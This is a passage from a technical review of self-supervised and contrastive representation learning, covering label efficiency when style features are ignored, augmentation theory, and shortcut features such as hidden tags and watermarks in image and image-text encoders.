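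$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n-d-1}.$$

*Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) gives a short proof that every coordinate adds $\sigma^2/(n-d-1)$ to the average error on a new example, whether or not it has anything to do with the label. If $Z$ is the table of training features, the estimated weights have covariance $\sigma^2(Z^\top Z)^{-1}$ around the true ones. Averaged over training sets, this equals $\sigma^2\Sigma^{-1}/(n-d-1)$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the features. Multiplying by $\Sigma$ cancels the inverse, and adding up the $d$ diagonal entries gives an error of $d\sigma^2/(n-d-1)$.

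Now let $\sigma^2=1$, and let the embedding hold ten content and ninety style coordinates, all independent. The label depends only on content.

| Labels | Excess error with all 100 features | Excess error with content alone |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 5.26 | 0.092 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 0.053 |
| 1,000 | 0.111 | 0.010 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.001 |

With 200 labels, the full probe, which uses the whole representation, has about twice the unavoidable error, while the content probe's error is only 5% above the unavoidable level. The full probe needs 1,991 labels to do as well as the content probe does with 200. As the number of labels grows, the full probe still needs about ten times as many as the content probe to reach the same error, but the difference between their errors shrinks towards zero.

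Below about 100 labels, the formula no longer applies to the full probe, because many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly. The usual choice is the set with the smallest norm. If the features have unit variance and the squares of the true weights add up to 1, the full probe's excess error with 50 labels is then 1.52, compared with 0.26 for the content probe and 1 for predicting zero every time.

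The covariance $\Sigma$ no longer appears in the formula, so it makes no difference whether long objects tend to be blue or whether the encoder has mixed its coordinates linearly. The number of coordinates does matter. If an embedding keeps the nuisance that Mikulasch and Zenke's theorem allows, a linear probe can still read the signal exactly, but it needs more labels to find it.

Real features are unlikely to give a lower error than Gaussian ones. *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (2019) shows that the Gaussian is almost the easiest case, and that no other estimator can guarantee a lower error than least squares for every possible set of weights. Doing better requires an assumption about the weights, such as that the style weights are zero. Penalising large weights makes a weaker assumption, and works well if the style coordinates have little variance, because the probe would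 need large weights to use them. A well-regularised probe can therefore achieve part of the reduction in data without removing style from the embedding.

### Averaging over irrelevant changes

The same saving appears well beyond least squares. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, consider a group of transformations $g$ that leave the distribution of the data unchanged, such as rotations of images that look equally natural either way up. Take any function $f$ of the data and average it over the transformations:

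$$\bar f(x)=\mathbb{E}_g\,f(gx).$$

The average has the same mean as the original, and its variance satisfies

$$\operatorname{Var} f(X)=\operatorname{Var}\bar f(X)+\mathbb{E}_X\operatorname{Var}_g f(gX).$$

The last term is the variation that comes from the irrelevant transformation alone, and averaging removes it. For example, if a predictor outputs $c+0.5s$, where $s$ is a standard normal style variable, averaging over $s$ leaves $c$ and removes a variance of 0.25. Chen and colleagues apply this averaging to estimators, losses and gradients.

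Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, proved that averaging a predictor over transformations lowers its error as well as its variance if the transformations change neither the true function nor the distribution of the inputs. They split the predictor into its average $\bar f$ and a remainder $f^\perp$ that averages to zero. Under these conditions, the remainder is uncorrelated with both the true function and $\bar f$, so removing it lowers the expected squared error by exactly $\mathbb{E}[f^\perp(X)^2]$. This holds for any predictor, including a neural network, and it justifies the common practice of averaging predictions over several augmented copies of a test image.

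For least squares, they calculated the expected improvement as

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{\dim A}{n-d-1},$$

where $\dim A$ is the number of weight directions that averaging cancels. In the example with 200 labels, let the transformation flip the signs of all ninety style coordinates. Averaging the predictions for an input and its flipped copy cancels the ninety style weights, which removes $90/99\approx0.91$ of the error and leaves 0.10.

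This is still about twice the error of the content probe, because the ten content weights are noisier when they come from a fit that also estimated ninety irrelevant ones. If the engineer adds the flipped copies to the training set instead, every product of a style coordinate with the label or with a content coordinate cancels. Least squares then sets the style weights to zero and fits the content weights as it would without the style features, with an error of 0.053. So it is better to ignore style before fitting the probe than to average it away afterwards. Augmentation does as well as removing the style features in this example, but Chen and colleagues show that it can't always match a model with the invariance built in.

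They also trained an image classifier on CIFAR10 with and without random flips and crops, using either the full training set or half of it. The augmentations improved accuracy in both cases, especially with half the data.

The exact results require the transformation to be completely irrelevant. When it is only nearly irrelevant, Chen and colleagues find that averaging reduces variance but adds bias. Suppose that one of the ninety style coordinates affects the label, with a weight of 0.3. Dropping all ninety then adds $0.3^2=0.09$ to the error however many labels there are, and that coordinate's contribution also acts as noise when the content probe is fitted. With 200 labels, the content probe's excess error is 0.15, still far below the full probe's 1.01. The two probes have equal error at 1,101 labels, and beyond that the full probe is better.

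### How many unlabelled images does the encoder need?

So far we have taken the content features as given, but self-supervised training has to learn them from a finite set of pairs. Esser, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar (2025) illustrate this stage with a small simulation in *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data*. The task is to tell which of two intersecting discs in three-dimensional space a point lies on. The number of labelled points is fixed at 15, while the number of unlabelled points ranges from 10 to 1,000.

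A flexible classifier trained on the 15 labels alone was right 70% of the time. Retraining it on its own guesses for the other points didn't help, and neither did adding unlabelled points to kernel principal component analysis, a classical method that uses no augmentations. But when VICReg learned a two-number embedding from augmented pairs, accuracy rose with the number of unlabelled points. One augmentation hid coordinates at random. The other rotated each point within its own disc, which improved accuracy greatly when there were many points but gave little advantage when there were few. That rotation is hypothetical, since it requires knowing the disc and hence the label. The simulation still shows that the unlabelled data helped only when the augmentations indicated what to ignore.

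The proof that alignment excludes style helps explain why the number of training images matters. Suppose an encoder ignores hue except for very elongated objects, which appear in one image out of 1,000. A training set of 1,000 images has a 37% chance of containing none of them, in which case the encoder's dependence on hue doesn't increase the training loss. With 10,000 images, the chance is about 0.005%. If the 1,000 images contain no such objects, making more augmented copies of them wouldn't reveal the dependence.

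The theorems about ideal training assume unlimited data, and *Understanding Latent Correlation-Based Multiview Learning and Self-Supervision* points out that most of them also assume a network that can represent any function. When data is limited, as it is in practice, a more flexible network can come closer to the ideal encoder, but it also has more ways to give both members of every training pair the same representation while still depending on style for other inputs.

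### Overlapping views

Another line of theory concerns when alignment groups images by class. Zhang, Wang and Wang (2025), in *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning*, begin with an encoder that maps all views of each photograph to that photograph's own random point on the sphere. Its alignment is perfect and its points are evenly spread, so it minimises InfoNCE. But photographs of the same class are no closer together than any others, and with many photographs a classifier does hardly better than guessing.

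In practice, augmentations can prevent this by making views of different photographs nearly identical. Tight crops of two different cars may each show only a wheel. The encoder has to give these crops the same embedding, and alignment then pulls the embeddings of the two photographs together. Zhang and colleagues draw a graph with a node for each photograph and an edge between any two that can produce the same view. If a class forms a connected graph, alignment can bring the embeddings of all its photographs together through a chain of overlaps, even if the first and last photographs have no view in common.

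Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}}$ be the loss of a classifier that compares an embedding with the average embedding of each class, and let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}$ be the contrastive loss, both adjusted for the number of candidates. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}}\le\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}+2D\varepsilon+4\sqrt{\alpha}+\frac{e}{\sqrt M}.$$

Here $D$ is the largest radius of any class's graph, $\varepsilon$ is the greatest distance between the embeddings of two paired views, $\alpha$ is the probability that paired views have different labels, $M$ is the number of negatives and $e\approx2.718$. Long chains, poor alignment and augmentations that change the class all weaken the guarantee.

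The bound is loose. With ten equally common classes, a constant encoder has an adjusted supervised loss of 0, and the best possible loss is about $-0.93$. If one pair in a hundred has mismatched labels, the term $4\sqrt\alpha$ alone is 0.4, over two fifths of that range. The bound shows which quantities matter, but an engineer couldn't use it to decide how many images to collect.

This account also differs from the theorems about content and style, which assume an invertible renderer. Such a renderer never produces the same view of two different cars, so an ideal encoder can keep them apart. If views do overlap and the graph of each class is connected, perfect alignment maps every image in a class to a single point. If different classes also map to different points, one label per class is enough, which is the fewest possible. However, the embedding then retains nothing that distinguishes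 one car from another.

#### How strong should augmentations be?

Augmentations can be too weak to connect images of the same class, or so strong that they connect images of different classes. Zhang and colleagues trained encoders on CIFAR10 with different ranges of random crops, and counted two images as connected if a pretrained network gave some of their views similar embeddings.

| Share of the image kept by the crop | Class accuracy | Overlap between images |
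|---|---|---|
| 99–100% | 25% | Most images isolated |
| 8–100% | 75% | 96.4% of connections within a class |
| 1–3% | 29% | 87.6% of connections between classes |

Their theory also implies that the augmentation strength needed to connect a class falls as the number of images grows, because the nearest neighbours are closer, and rises with the dimension of the data. A standard result on random graphs indicates how fast it changes. The distance needed to connect $N$ points spread evenly in $d$ dimensions scales roughly as $(\log N/N)^{1/d}$. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 points reduces this distance by 63% in two dimensions but by only 2% in a hundred. More images can therefore replace stronger augmentations, but how many are needed depends heavily on the number of independent ways the images can vary.

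Two real photographs rarely produce exactly the same view. *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* therefore replaces overlap with two distances in the embedding space:

1. the distance from a view of one image to the closest view of another image in the same class, which stronger augmentation tends to reduce;
2. the greatest distance between two views of the same image, which stronger augmentation tends to increase.

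The loss of a classifier based on class averages is then at most a multiple of the contrastive loss, minus a correction for negatives that share the image's class, plus the first distance and five times the second. If each image's embedding is the average of its views' embeddings, the factor of five becomes one.

The multiple is a problem because it can be very large. It equals one divided by the probability that no negative belongs to the same class as the image. With 100 equally common classes and 1,023 negatives, it is about 29,000, and it multiplies the distances too. Zhang and colleagues criticise bounds of this kind because they grow with the number of negatives, whereas in practice more negatives often help. Other treatments of the negatives can replace this one in the augmentation-aware analysis, so its point about the two distances doesn't depend on the multiple.

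The experiments are stronger evidence than the size of the bound. On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, two collections of small photographs, the crop sizes and colour-change probabilities that minimised the sum of the two distances also gave the highest accuracy. A version of the bound for finite training sets adds terms for estimation error, which normally shrink as the number of training examples grows. More examples do not reduce the two distances unless the augmentations or the encoder also change.

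### Can more unlabelled images replace better augmentations?

Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, answer this for linear models, where they can solve the training problem exactly. Their data have $k$ useful directions and several irrelevant ones that contain only noise. The encoder outputs $k$ numbers and should keep the useful directions. An augmentation adds two kinds of random disturbance to each example: a general one, and one that imitates the irrelevant noise with its variance multiplied by $\alpha^2$. A larger $\alpha$ means that the augmentation is better aligned with what the encoder should ignore. ("Alignment" in this sense describes the augmentation and not the training objective.)

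They compare two kinds of self-supervised training. *Joint embedding* methods align the embeddings of two views. *Reconstruction* methods train an encoder and a decoder to recover the original example from an augmented copy.

In supervised learning, enough examples make up for a poor augmentation. The irrelevant noise is independent of the label, so its estimated weight goes to zero as $n$ grows, whatever the value of $\alpha$. By contrast, each of the two self-supervised methods succeeds only if $\alpha$ exceeds a threshold, even with infinitely many examples.

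An example with one useful and one irrelevant direction shows where the thresholds come from. Let the useful direction have variance 1, and suppose that the general disturbance adds a variance of 0.5 to it. Let the irrelevant direction have variance $v$, to which the augmentation adds $\alpha^2v$. Joint embedding keeps the direction with the higher correlation between views, and these correlations are

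$$\frac{1}{1+0.5}\approx0.67\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{v}{v+\alpha^2v}=\frac{1}{1+\alpha^2}.$$

The useful direction wins if $\alpha^2>0.5$, regardless of $v$. Reconstruction keeps the direction that explains more of the original variance, so large features have an advantage. It compares

$$\frac{1^2}{1+0.5}\approx0.67\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{v^2}{v+\alpha^2v}=\frac{v}{1+\alpha^2},$$

and needs $\alpha^2>1.5v-1$.

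| Variance of the irrelevant direction | Joint embedding needs $\alpha^2$ above | Reconstruction needs $\alpha^2$ above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | No requirement |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 14 |

Reconstruction is therefore safer when irrelevant features are weak and nobody knows which augmentations to use, while joint embedding is safer when irrelevant features are strong. Both rankings are properties of the whole population, so a larger sample would estimate them more precisely but not change them.

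The joint-embedding threshold also agrees with the theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues. If the augmentations leave the useful direction unchanged, its correlation between views is 1, and the model excludes the irrelevant direction if the augmentations disturb it at all. When augmentations also disturb content, as crops do, the model excludes style only if style varies more between views than content does, relative to their overall variances.

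The result depends on the embedding having only $k$ outputs. In the example, an encoder with two outputs would keep both directions, and a probe could then learn to ignore the irrelevant one. A poorly chosen augmentation would then increase the number of labels needed, but the useful feature would still be recoverable.

Van Assel and colleagues confirmed the predicted pattern for linear models on handwritten digits with added noise. They then tested deep networks on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with pixelation, Gaussian noise or zoom blur added at increasing severity. From the mildest to the most severe level, the accuracy of the reconstruction method MAE fell by an average of 25.1% relative to its starting value. The joint-embedding methods DINO and BYOL lost 10.5% and 12.4%. Under severe pixelation, MAE scored 46.8% and DINO 60.2%. These results fit the theory, but the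 methods also differ in their training recipes, and BYOL used a different type of network, so the training objective may not explain the whole difference.

In another test, VICReg trained on CIFAR10 photographs with heavy artificial fog separated the classes poorly. Adding light fog as an augmentation improved the separation. This supports the advice to use augmentations that imitate the irrelevant variation, at least when the engineer knows what it is.

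### Training without handcrafted augmentations

Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues (2024) seem to contradict much of this in *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning*. They retrained DINOv2 on ImageNet-1k (about a million images), the larger ImageNet-22k, and LVD-142M (142 million images). DINOv2 trains a network to match the output of a slowly updated copy of itself on a different crop of the same image. A second loss trains the network to predict the features of hidden patches in a crop.

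They compared four ways of making the views. *Original* uses DINOv2's usual augmentations, with different colour changes, blurs and flips for each crop. *Shared* applies the same colour changes, blur and flip to every crop of an image, but varies them between images. *Crop + Resize* leaves these changes out. *Crop* also leaves out random resizing, so the views differ only in position, field of view and hidden patches.

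Shared gives the network as many differently coloured images as Original does, but never trains it to match two differently coloured views. An image's random colour change therefore becomes content instead of style. Comparing Shared with Original isolates the effect of enforcing invariance to colour changes, and comparing it with Crop + Resize isolates the effect of more varied images.

In the table, accuracy is the ImageNet classification accuracy of a linear probe on encoders trained on LVD-142M. Similarity is the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of 16 augmented copies of an image, measured with encoders trained on ImageNet-22k.

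| Views | Accuracy | Accuracy without hidden patches | Similarity of augmented copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.4% | 84.0% | 0.69 |
| Shared | 84.0% | 82.6% | 0.64 |
| Crop + Resize | 83.5% | 82.6% | 0.58 |
| Crop | 83.4% | 82.1% | 0.56 |

Not enforcing the invariance hurt performance less as the dataset grew. Shared was 1.3 points behind Original after training on ImageNet-1k, 1.0 behind after ImageNet-22k and 0.4 behind after LVD-142M. In earlier experiments on ImageNet-1k, keeping only crops and resizing lowered performance far more, by 27.6 points for SimCLR and 13.1 for BYOL.

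On ImageNet-1k, Crop + Resize did much worse than Shared, although neither enforces invariance to colour. Longer training made the encoders trained without colour changes worse on ImageNet-1k, probably through overfitting, but improved them on the larger datasets. Larger networks also depended more on augmentations. The gap between Original and the better of the two cropping methods grew from 0.6 points for the smaller networks to 1.5 for the largest. Moutakanni and colleagues conclude that augmentations help mainly by adding to the training data, and that invariance is useful but secondary. Augmentations also helped more in short training runs, which suggests that they make optimisation easier.

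Part of the difference from earlier work came from tuning. Crop + Resize scored 49.6% on ImageNet-1k with settings meant for long runs on large datasets, and 78.7% with settings chosen for ImageNet-1k. Changing the learning rate alone accounted for most of the improvement. Someone who tried only the first settings would have concluded that the augmentations were necessary.

There is strong evidence that varied data matter, but more limited evidence that invariance is secondary. All four methods still align different crops, so they train the network to ignore an object's position and which part of it is visible. The small gap on LVD-142M also depends on the hidden-patch loss. Without that loss, Shared is 1.4 points behind Original, about the same gap as on ImageNet-1k with the loss. Moutakanni and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only one training algorithm.

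Enforcing invariance did not consistently help on tasks unlike the training data. With encoders trained on ImageNet-22k, Shared beat Original by 2.3 and 1.9 points on two collections of chest X-rays, but lost 1.4 points on traffic signs. Crop gained 4.8 points on traffic signs and lost 3.2 on logos.

### How far the two accounts agree

Feigin and colleagues write that the usual explanations of augmentation are hard, and sometimes impossible, to reconcile with results like these. Their construction for kernel models leaves half of the views unchanged and projects the others onto the features the encoder should learn. These views are neither diverse nor realistic, but the projection still specifies what to keep and what to ignore, because it deletes everything except the target features. Cropping alone may work so well for a similar reason.

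The label calculation also helps explain the puzzle, because the linear probe for ImageNet learns from over a million labelled images. With 1,000 features and a million labels, the excess error in the least-squares formula is only about $0.001\sigma^2$, so discarding even 900 of the features could reduce the error by no more than that. The formula is for regression and only a rough guide to classification, but it suggests that this test could hardly detect whether ignoring colour reduces the number of labels needed. Comparing Shared and Original again with five or ten labels per class would be much more informative.

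Van Assel and colleagues' thresholds also concern a harder case, where strong irrelevant features compete with useful ones for a limited number of outputs. DINOv2's embedding is wide enough to hold both colour and class, and if it does, a probe with plenty of labels can ignore the colour. The theory of overlapping views also predicts that weaker augmentations should be enough as the dataset grows, as Moutakanni and colleagues observed.

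The accounts still disagree about irrelevant variation that no augmentation changes. Van Assel and colleagues give the example of batch effects in single-cell measurements, where differences between experimental runs can be larger than the biological differences of interest. In their model, collecting more cells of the same kind would not help a narrow encoder ignore the batch. Moutakanni and colleagues' results on photographs give little reason to doubt this, because cropping already changes much of what is irrelevant in a photograph, such as the background and the object's position.

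## Does ignoring style prevent shortcut solutions?

Suppose that every photograph in a training set carries a random 16-bit tag, hidden in a few pixels, and that both views of a photograph have the same tag. There are 65,536 possible tags. In a batch of 256 photographs, the chance that none of the other 255 has the same tag as a given photograph is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{65{,}536}\right)^{255}\approx 0.996 .$$

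An encoder that uses only the tag can therefore identify the true partner about 99.6% of the time. If the temperature is low enough to keep different tags well apart, its InfoNCE loss is about 0.003, compared with 5.55 for guessing. Learning the shapes of objects could lower the loss by at most another 0.003, so training gives almost no pressure to learn them. The tag is a *shortcut*, a feature that lets the network solve the training task without learning the information that later tasks need.

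The tag is also content, because both views share it. Ideal training would store both the tag and the shape. An encoder that uses only the tag has at most 65,536 different outputs, which can't fill a cube evenly, so an exact entropy term would rule out this encoder. But InfoNCE compares each photograph with only a few hundred others, and the tag is enough to tell those apart.

The chance of a unique tag is 99.6% whether the dataset has ten thousand photographs or a billion. The encoder matches new tagged photographs just as well, so it isn't overfitting, and a low loss on held-out data would not reveal the problem. A batch of 65,536 photographs would reduce the chance of a unique tag to 37%, but a 32-bit tag would bring it back to almost 100%.

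A cue with fewer possible values leaves the encoder more to learn. If eight photo agencies each use their own watermark, an encoder that reads only the watermark cannot rule out about 32 wrong candidates, and its loss is about 3.5.

### Cues that augmentation can vary

Colour can work much like the tag. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced SimCLR in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* and plotted the pixel intensities of several crops from two photographs. Crops of the same photograph had similar histograms, and the histograms alone could distinguish the two photographs. They suspected that networks use this cue to match crops. With any single augmentation, their encoder matched views almost perfectly but learned a poor embedding, as also happened on Causal3DIdent. Combining augmentations made the matching harder and the embedding much better.

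Colour distortion turns the histogram into style. The table gives ImageNet accuracy for networks trained with crops and increasing amounts of colour distortion.

| Colour distortion | SimCLR | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|
| One eighth of full strength | 59.6% | 77.0% |
| One quarter | 61.0% | 76.7% |
| One half | 62.6% | 76.5% |
| Full strength | 63.2% | 75.7% |
| Full strength, with blur | 64.5% | 75.4% |

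The same distortion helped SimCLR and slightly harmed the networks trained with labels. This fits the shortcut explanation, because a colour histogram is nearly enough to solve SimCLR's matching task but predicts an object's class poorly. If the distortion helped only by making the data more varied, we would expect it to help both kinds of network.

The harm from the colour cue also depends on the training method. On Moutakanni and colleagues' largest dataset, giving every crop of an image the same colour change hardly affected DINOv2, which doesn't have to pick out the matching crop from a batch.

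Some shortcuts come from the training code rather than the images. Batch normalisation rescales a network's activations using the mean and variance of the examples that one chip processes together. SimCLR processes both views of an image on the same chip, so these statistics leak information about which views belong together. Image augmentation cannot remove this leak. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues removed it by computing the statistics across all chips.

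### Cues that both views keep

A watermark that survives every augmentation is content by definition, so an encoder that ignores style perfectly will still keep it. That would be harmless if the encoder also kept the rest of the content. *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* (Chen, Luo and Li, 2020) tests whether it does.

One experiment added extra channels to each image, next to red, green and blue, and filled them with a random number in binary. The augmentations changed only the colour channels, so both views of an image kept the same number. A few bits sharply reduced the accuracy of a linear probe on handwritten digits, CIFAR10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR10, fewer than 15 bits were enough to make the encoder ignore the picture completely. Other contrastive losses, larger batches and a memory of past negatives did not prevent this. BYOL, which uses no negatives, had the same problem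 in preliminary tests. The bits did much less harm to a variational autoencoder, which has to reconstruct the picture as well as the bits.

Chen, Luo and Li trace the problem to the part of the loss that spreads embeddings apart, which stops improving after a few bits. They found that each additional bit requires the batch to grow by a constant factor, so 30 bits would take a batch of more than a billion examples. The same happens in the tag example because doubling the number of possible tags halves the number of photographs that share one.

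A shortcut can also be a reasonable feature. In another experiment, each image contained two handwritten digits. One was always 20 pixels wide, and the other ranged from 20 to 80 pixels. The table gives the accuracy of a linear probe for the small digit.

| Training | Other digit 20 pixels | 50 pixels | 60 pixels | 80 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 99.1% | 99.2% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| SimCLR, temperature 0.05 | 97.8% | 96.5% | 88.5% | 39.9% |
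| SimCLR, temperature 0.2 | 98.7% | 87.5% | 24.9% | 20.3% |
| None (random network) | 16.5% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.5% |

SimCLR recognised the larger digit at least 97% of the time in every case. When the larger digit was big enough, SimCLR learned almost nothing about the smaller one. The number of digits did not cause this, since accuracy was 98.9% both with one digit and with eight digits of equal size.

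Chen, Luo and Li acknowledge that these datasets are not fully realistic. But real photographs contain similar cues, such as camera and compression traces, which Ramos and colleagues found in the representations of many encoders.

### Why a minimal loss is no guarantee

Training for longer, or with a better optimiser, may not recover the missing features. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) proved in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* that an encoder can minimise the loss perfectly and still lack them.

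An embedding with too few dimensions for all the content can leave some of it out and still minimise the loss. Suppose colour and shape are independent points on a sphere, with all positions equally likely, and the embedding is a point on a sphere of the same dimension. An encoder that outputs only the colour reaches the lowest possible InfoNCE loss in the limit of many negatives, and so does one that outputs only the shape.

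Robinson and colleagues also trained 33 encoders with different settings on images that combined ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures. Encoders with a lower loss tended to be better at predicting colour but worse at predicting shape and texture. In a smaller test of seven encoders on photographs with digits pasted on them, a lower loss went with better recognition of the digits and worse recognition of the photographed objects. Choosing the encoder with the lowest loss would therefore have meant choosing the one that relied most on the shortcut.

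Making the task harder changes which features the encoder learns. Lowering the temperature or choosing negatives that resemble the original improved the encoder's representation of shape and texture but worsened its representation of colour. A second theorem explains this trade-off by showing that ideal training discards any feature that all the candidates share. For example, colour can't help to identify the partner if every candidate is red.

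To avoid this trade-off, Robinson and colleagues proposed *implicit feature modification*. It moves the partner's embedding away from the original by a small amount $\varepsilon$ and moves the negatives towards it by the same amount. If the original's similarity is $a$ to its partner and $b_i$ to the $i$-th negative, the loss becomes

$$\log\Big(1+\sum_i e^{(b_i-a+2\varepsilon)/\tau}\Big) .$$

Training minimises the average of this loss and the ordinary one. Suppose the similarity is 0.9 for the partner and 0.1 for each of 255 negatives, with $\tau=0.1$. The ordinary loss is then 0.08, so training can lower it only slightly further. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ the modified loss is 0.49, so training still pushes the encoder to learn more differences between the partner and the negatives.

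On the images with known colour, shape and texture, this improved the prediction of all three at every temperature tested. The gains on ordinary data were smaller. On ImageNet-100, accuracy with the contrastive method MoCo-v2 rose from 80.4% to 81.1%. On lung scans, the $R^2$ for predicting the result of a breathing test rose from 0.57 to 0.62.

An encoder could reduce the modified loss without finding a new feature. In the tag example, it could move the embeddings of different tags further apart.

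### Why training favours the easy cue

If encoders with the same loss can keep different features, the training algorithm must influence which encoder results. Gradient descent tends to find simple solutions. Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) analysed this tendency in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* by studying the solution with the smallest weights.

The encoder is linear. Each image contains a class feature (such as dog or cat), a subclass feature (such as fluffy or not) and one of many irrelevant features (such as a grassy background). When the embedding is too small to hold everything, the solution with the smallest weights keeps the features that vary most across the dataset. If the class feature isn't among them, this solution omits it completely, although other solutions with the same training loss keep it. In simulations with gradient descent, the encoder stopped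 using the class feature once an irrelevant feature had higher variance.

A larger embedding should therefore help. Xue and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100 with one random bit added to each image. Widening the network and its embedding raised accuracy on the 100 classes from 11.7% to 38.5%. The wider networks were also more powerful in general, so the larger embedding may not explain the whole improvement.

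A second theorem assumes that every image has its own irrelevant feature, and that the augmentations leave this feature unchanged but slightly disturb the class feature. The solution with the smallest weights then ignores the class feature, however large the embedding is. In the experiments, a larger embedding didn't help when handwritten digits came with 15 random bits. The cause is weak augmentation, and the remedy is to disturb the irrelevant feature more.

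The assumption of unique features requires the number of possible irrelevant features to be much larger than the square of the number of images. As a dataset grows, ordinary backgrounds begin to repeat and this condition fails. The theorem then no longer implies that the encoder will lose the class, but it doesn't guarantee that the encoder will learn it either.

### Shortcuts between images and captions

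These results from 2020 to 2023 mostly concern two views of one image. More recent work has found similar shortcuts in image-text training, where engineers can't easily remove them with data augmentation.

In *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024) put the same identification number on an image and at the end of its captions. They used these data to fine-tune CLIP and to train a smaller model, VSE++, from scratch. Adding the number to only the images or only the captions did little or no harm, so the number did not hide anything important. When both had the number, the models matched images and captions perfectly as long as the test data had numbers too.

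The table gives results on test data that contains no numbers. The score is the sum of six retrieval rates, with a maximum of 600. Where two sets of runs gave different results, the table includes both.

| Model and dataset | Trained without numbers | Trained with numbers | With caption reconstruction | With feature modification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 544 | 436–437 | 464 | 495 |
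| CLIP, MS-COCO | 447 | 149–159 | 223 | 236 |
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 409 | 3 | 275 | 3 |
| VSE++, MS-COCO | 364 | 1 | 71 | 1 |

VSE++ learned nothing useful except the number. CLIP did worse after fine-tuning than before, so it had lost features. The theory of incomplete captions can't explain this, because the models could still have learned the objects that every caption mentioned.

Robinson and colleagues' feature modification helped CLIP but not VSE++. The other remedy requires the caption embedding to predict the output of a separate, pretrained sentence encoder, so the embedding can't discard the rest of the caption. This recovered part of VSE++'s performance. On MS-COCO, neither remedy came close to the results obtained without the numbers.

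Natural captions have shortcuts as well. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) reports that long captions usually open with a one-sentence summary, and that training on them concentrates the model's attention on the opening and weakens the match with the details that follow. Its remedy, DeBias-CLIP, removes the summary and samples from the other sentences, which improved retrieval with both long and short texts. *SuperCLIP* (2025) reports that a larger share of detailed captions tends to make CLIP worse, and adds a classification loss that makes better use of the details.

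In the examples so far, the encoder learns the shortcut instead of the meaning. *Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining* (2026) describes how a model can also learn shortcuts after it has learned the meaning. Many X-rays show the same finding, so several reports in a batch may fit a given image. If four reports fit equally well, a model that has learned the findings perfectly gives each a probability of one quarter, and its loss is $\log 4\approx1.39$. It can lower the loss further only by using details that identify the original pair, such as the wording of the report or a marker at the border of the image. The representations of images with the same finding then move apart, and a plain description of the finding no longer retrieves them reliably.

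Larger batches may make this worse because they contain more reports that fit, so incidental details become more useful to the encoder. But a larger batch helps with a tag that has few values, because more of the candidates share the tag.

### Varying the cue on purpose

Colour distortion works because it changes the cue without changing the image's partner. *Disentangling Content from Style to Overcome Shortcut Learning* (Fu, Dong and Meng, 2025) applies this idea to texture and to reconstruction methods.

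Fu and colleagues first trained MAE on ImageNet-100 and tested it on the same kinds of images repainted in the style of other pictures. After 1,600 passes through the data, accuracy was 70.3% on ordinary images and 12.6% on repainted ones. Accuracy on repainted images had peaked at 13.2% after 1,000 passes, and they interpret the later decline as the network unlearning robust features in favour of texture. But the decline is small, and a network pretrained on repainted images also got slightly worse on both test sets late in training. The large gap in accuracy between ordinary and repainted images is better evidence that the network depends on texture.

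Repainting the training images is not enough by itself. If a reconstruction method has to reproduce the repainted version, the network can learn to copy the new texture. The method that Fu and colleagues propose, HyGDL, therefore works as follows:

1. Repaint each image by giving its feature maps the mean and variance of another picture's.
2. Align the embeddings of the original and the repainted image, and take their average as the direction of the content.
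3. Split each embedding into a part along this direction and a perpendicular remainder, which serves as the style.
4. Train a decoder to reconstruct each version from a partly hidden original and that version's style.

The description above uses a single content direction for simplicity, but the main experiments use two. On PACS, which shows seven kinds of object as photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, HyGDL averaged 58.1% on kinds of picture it had not trained on. MAE with repainted images scored 52.7% and SimCLR 50.1%. HyGDL scored 51.8% without the alignment step and 37.7% without reconstruction. CycleMAE, which also used ImageNet for pretraining, reached 71.4%. The difference in pretraining data makes the comparison unequal, but it suggests that a larger and more varied dataset can reduce dependence on texture more than HyGDL's way of separating content from style.

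HyGDL also relies on someone having identified texture as the problem. A watermark whose outline survived the repainting would still be content.

Another approach leaves the shortcut in the embedding and makes the classifier less sensitive to it. *Shortcut Invariance* (Pal, Varshney and Rai, 2025) adds noise to each coordinate in proportion to its correlation with the label, assuming that shortcuts have the strongest correlations. For small amounts of noise, this penalises the classifier's squared sensitivity to a coordinate in proportion to the square of that correlation, so a coordinate with a correlation of 0.9 incurs nine times the penalty of one with 0.3. The method needs labels and an embedding that still holds the intended features, so it couldn't help VSE++ after training with identification numbers, which left almost no other features to use.

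### Which shortcuts does more data remove?

More data removes a shortcut if the new examples contradict it. A network trained on a few thousand X-rays might memorise that one unusual phrase goes with one unusual border marker. This coincidence won't hold for new patients, so it becomes less useful as the dataset grows. But if a hospital's markers always appear with its radiologists' standard phrases, more data from that hospital will reinforce the link.

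In *Intervention, Not Shared Latents*, Xu, Zeng and Paisley (2026) measured how many exceptions a network needs to avoid a shortcut. They simulated events that determine both a video and its sound, and gave each video an appearance that has no effect on the sound. During training, they tied the appearance to the event in a fixed share of the examples. The table gives the error in predicting the sound when appearance and event are independent.

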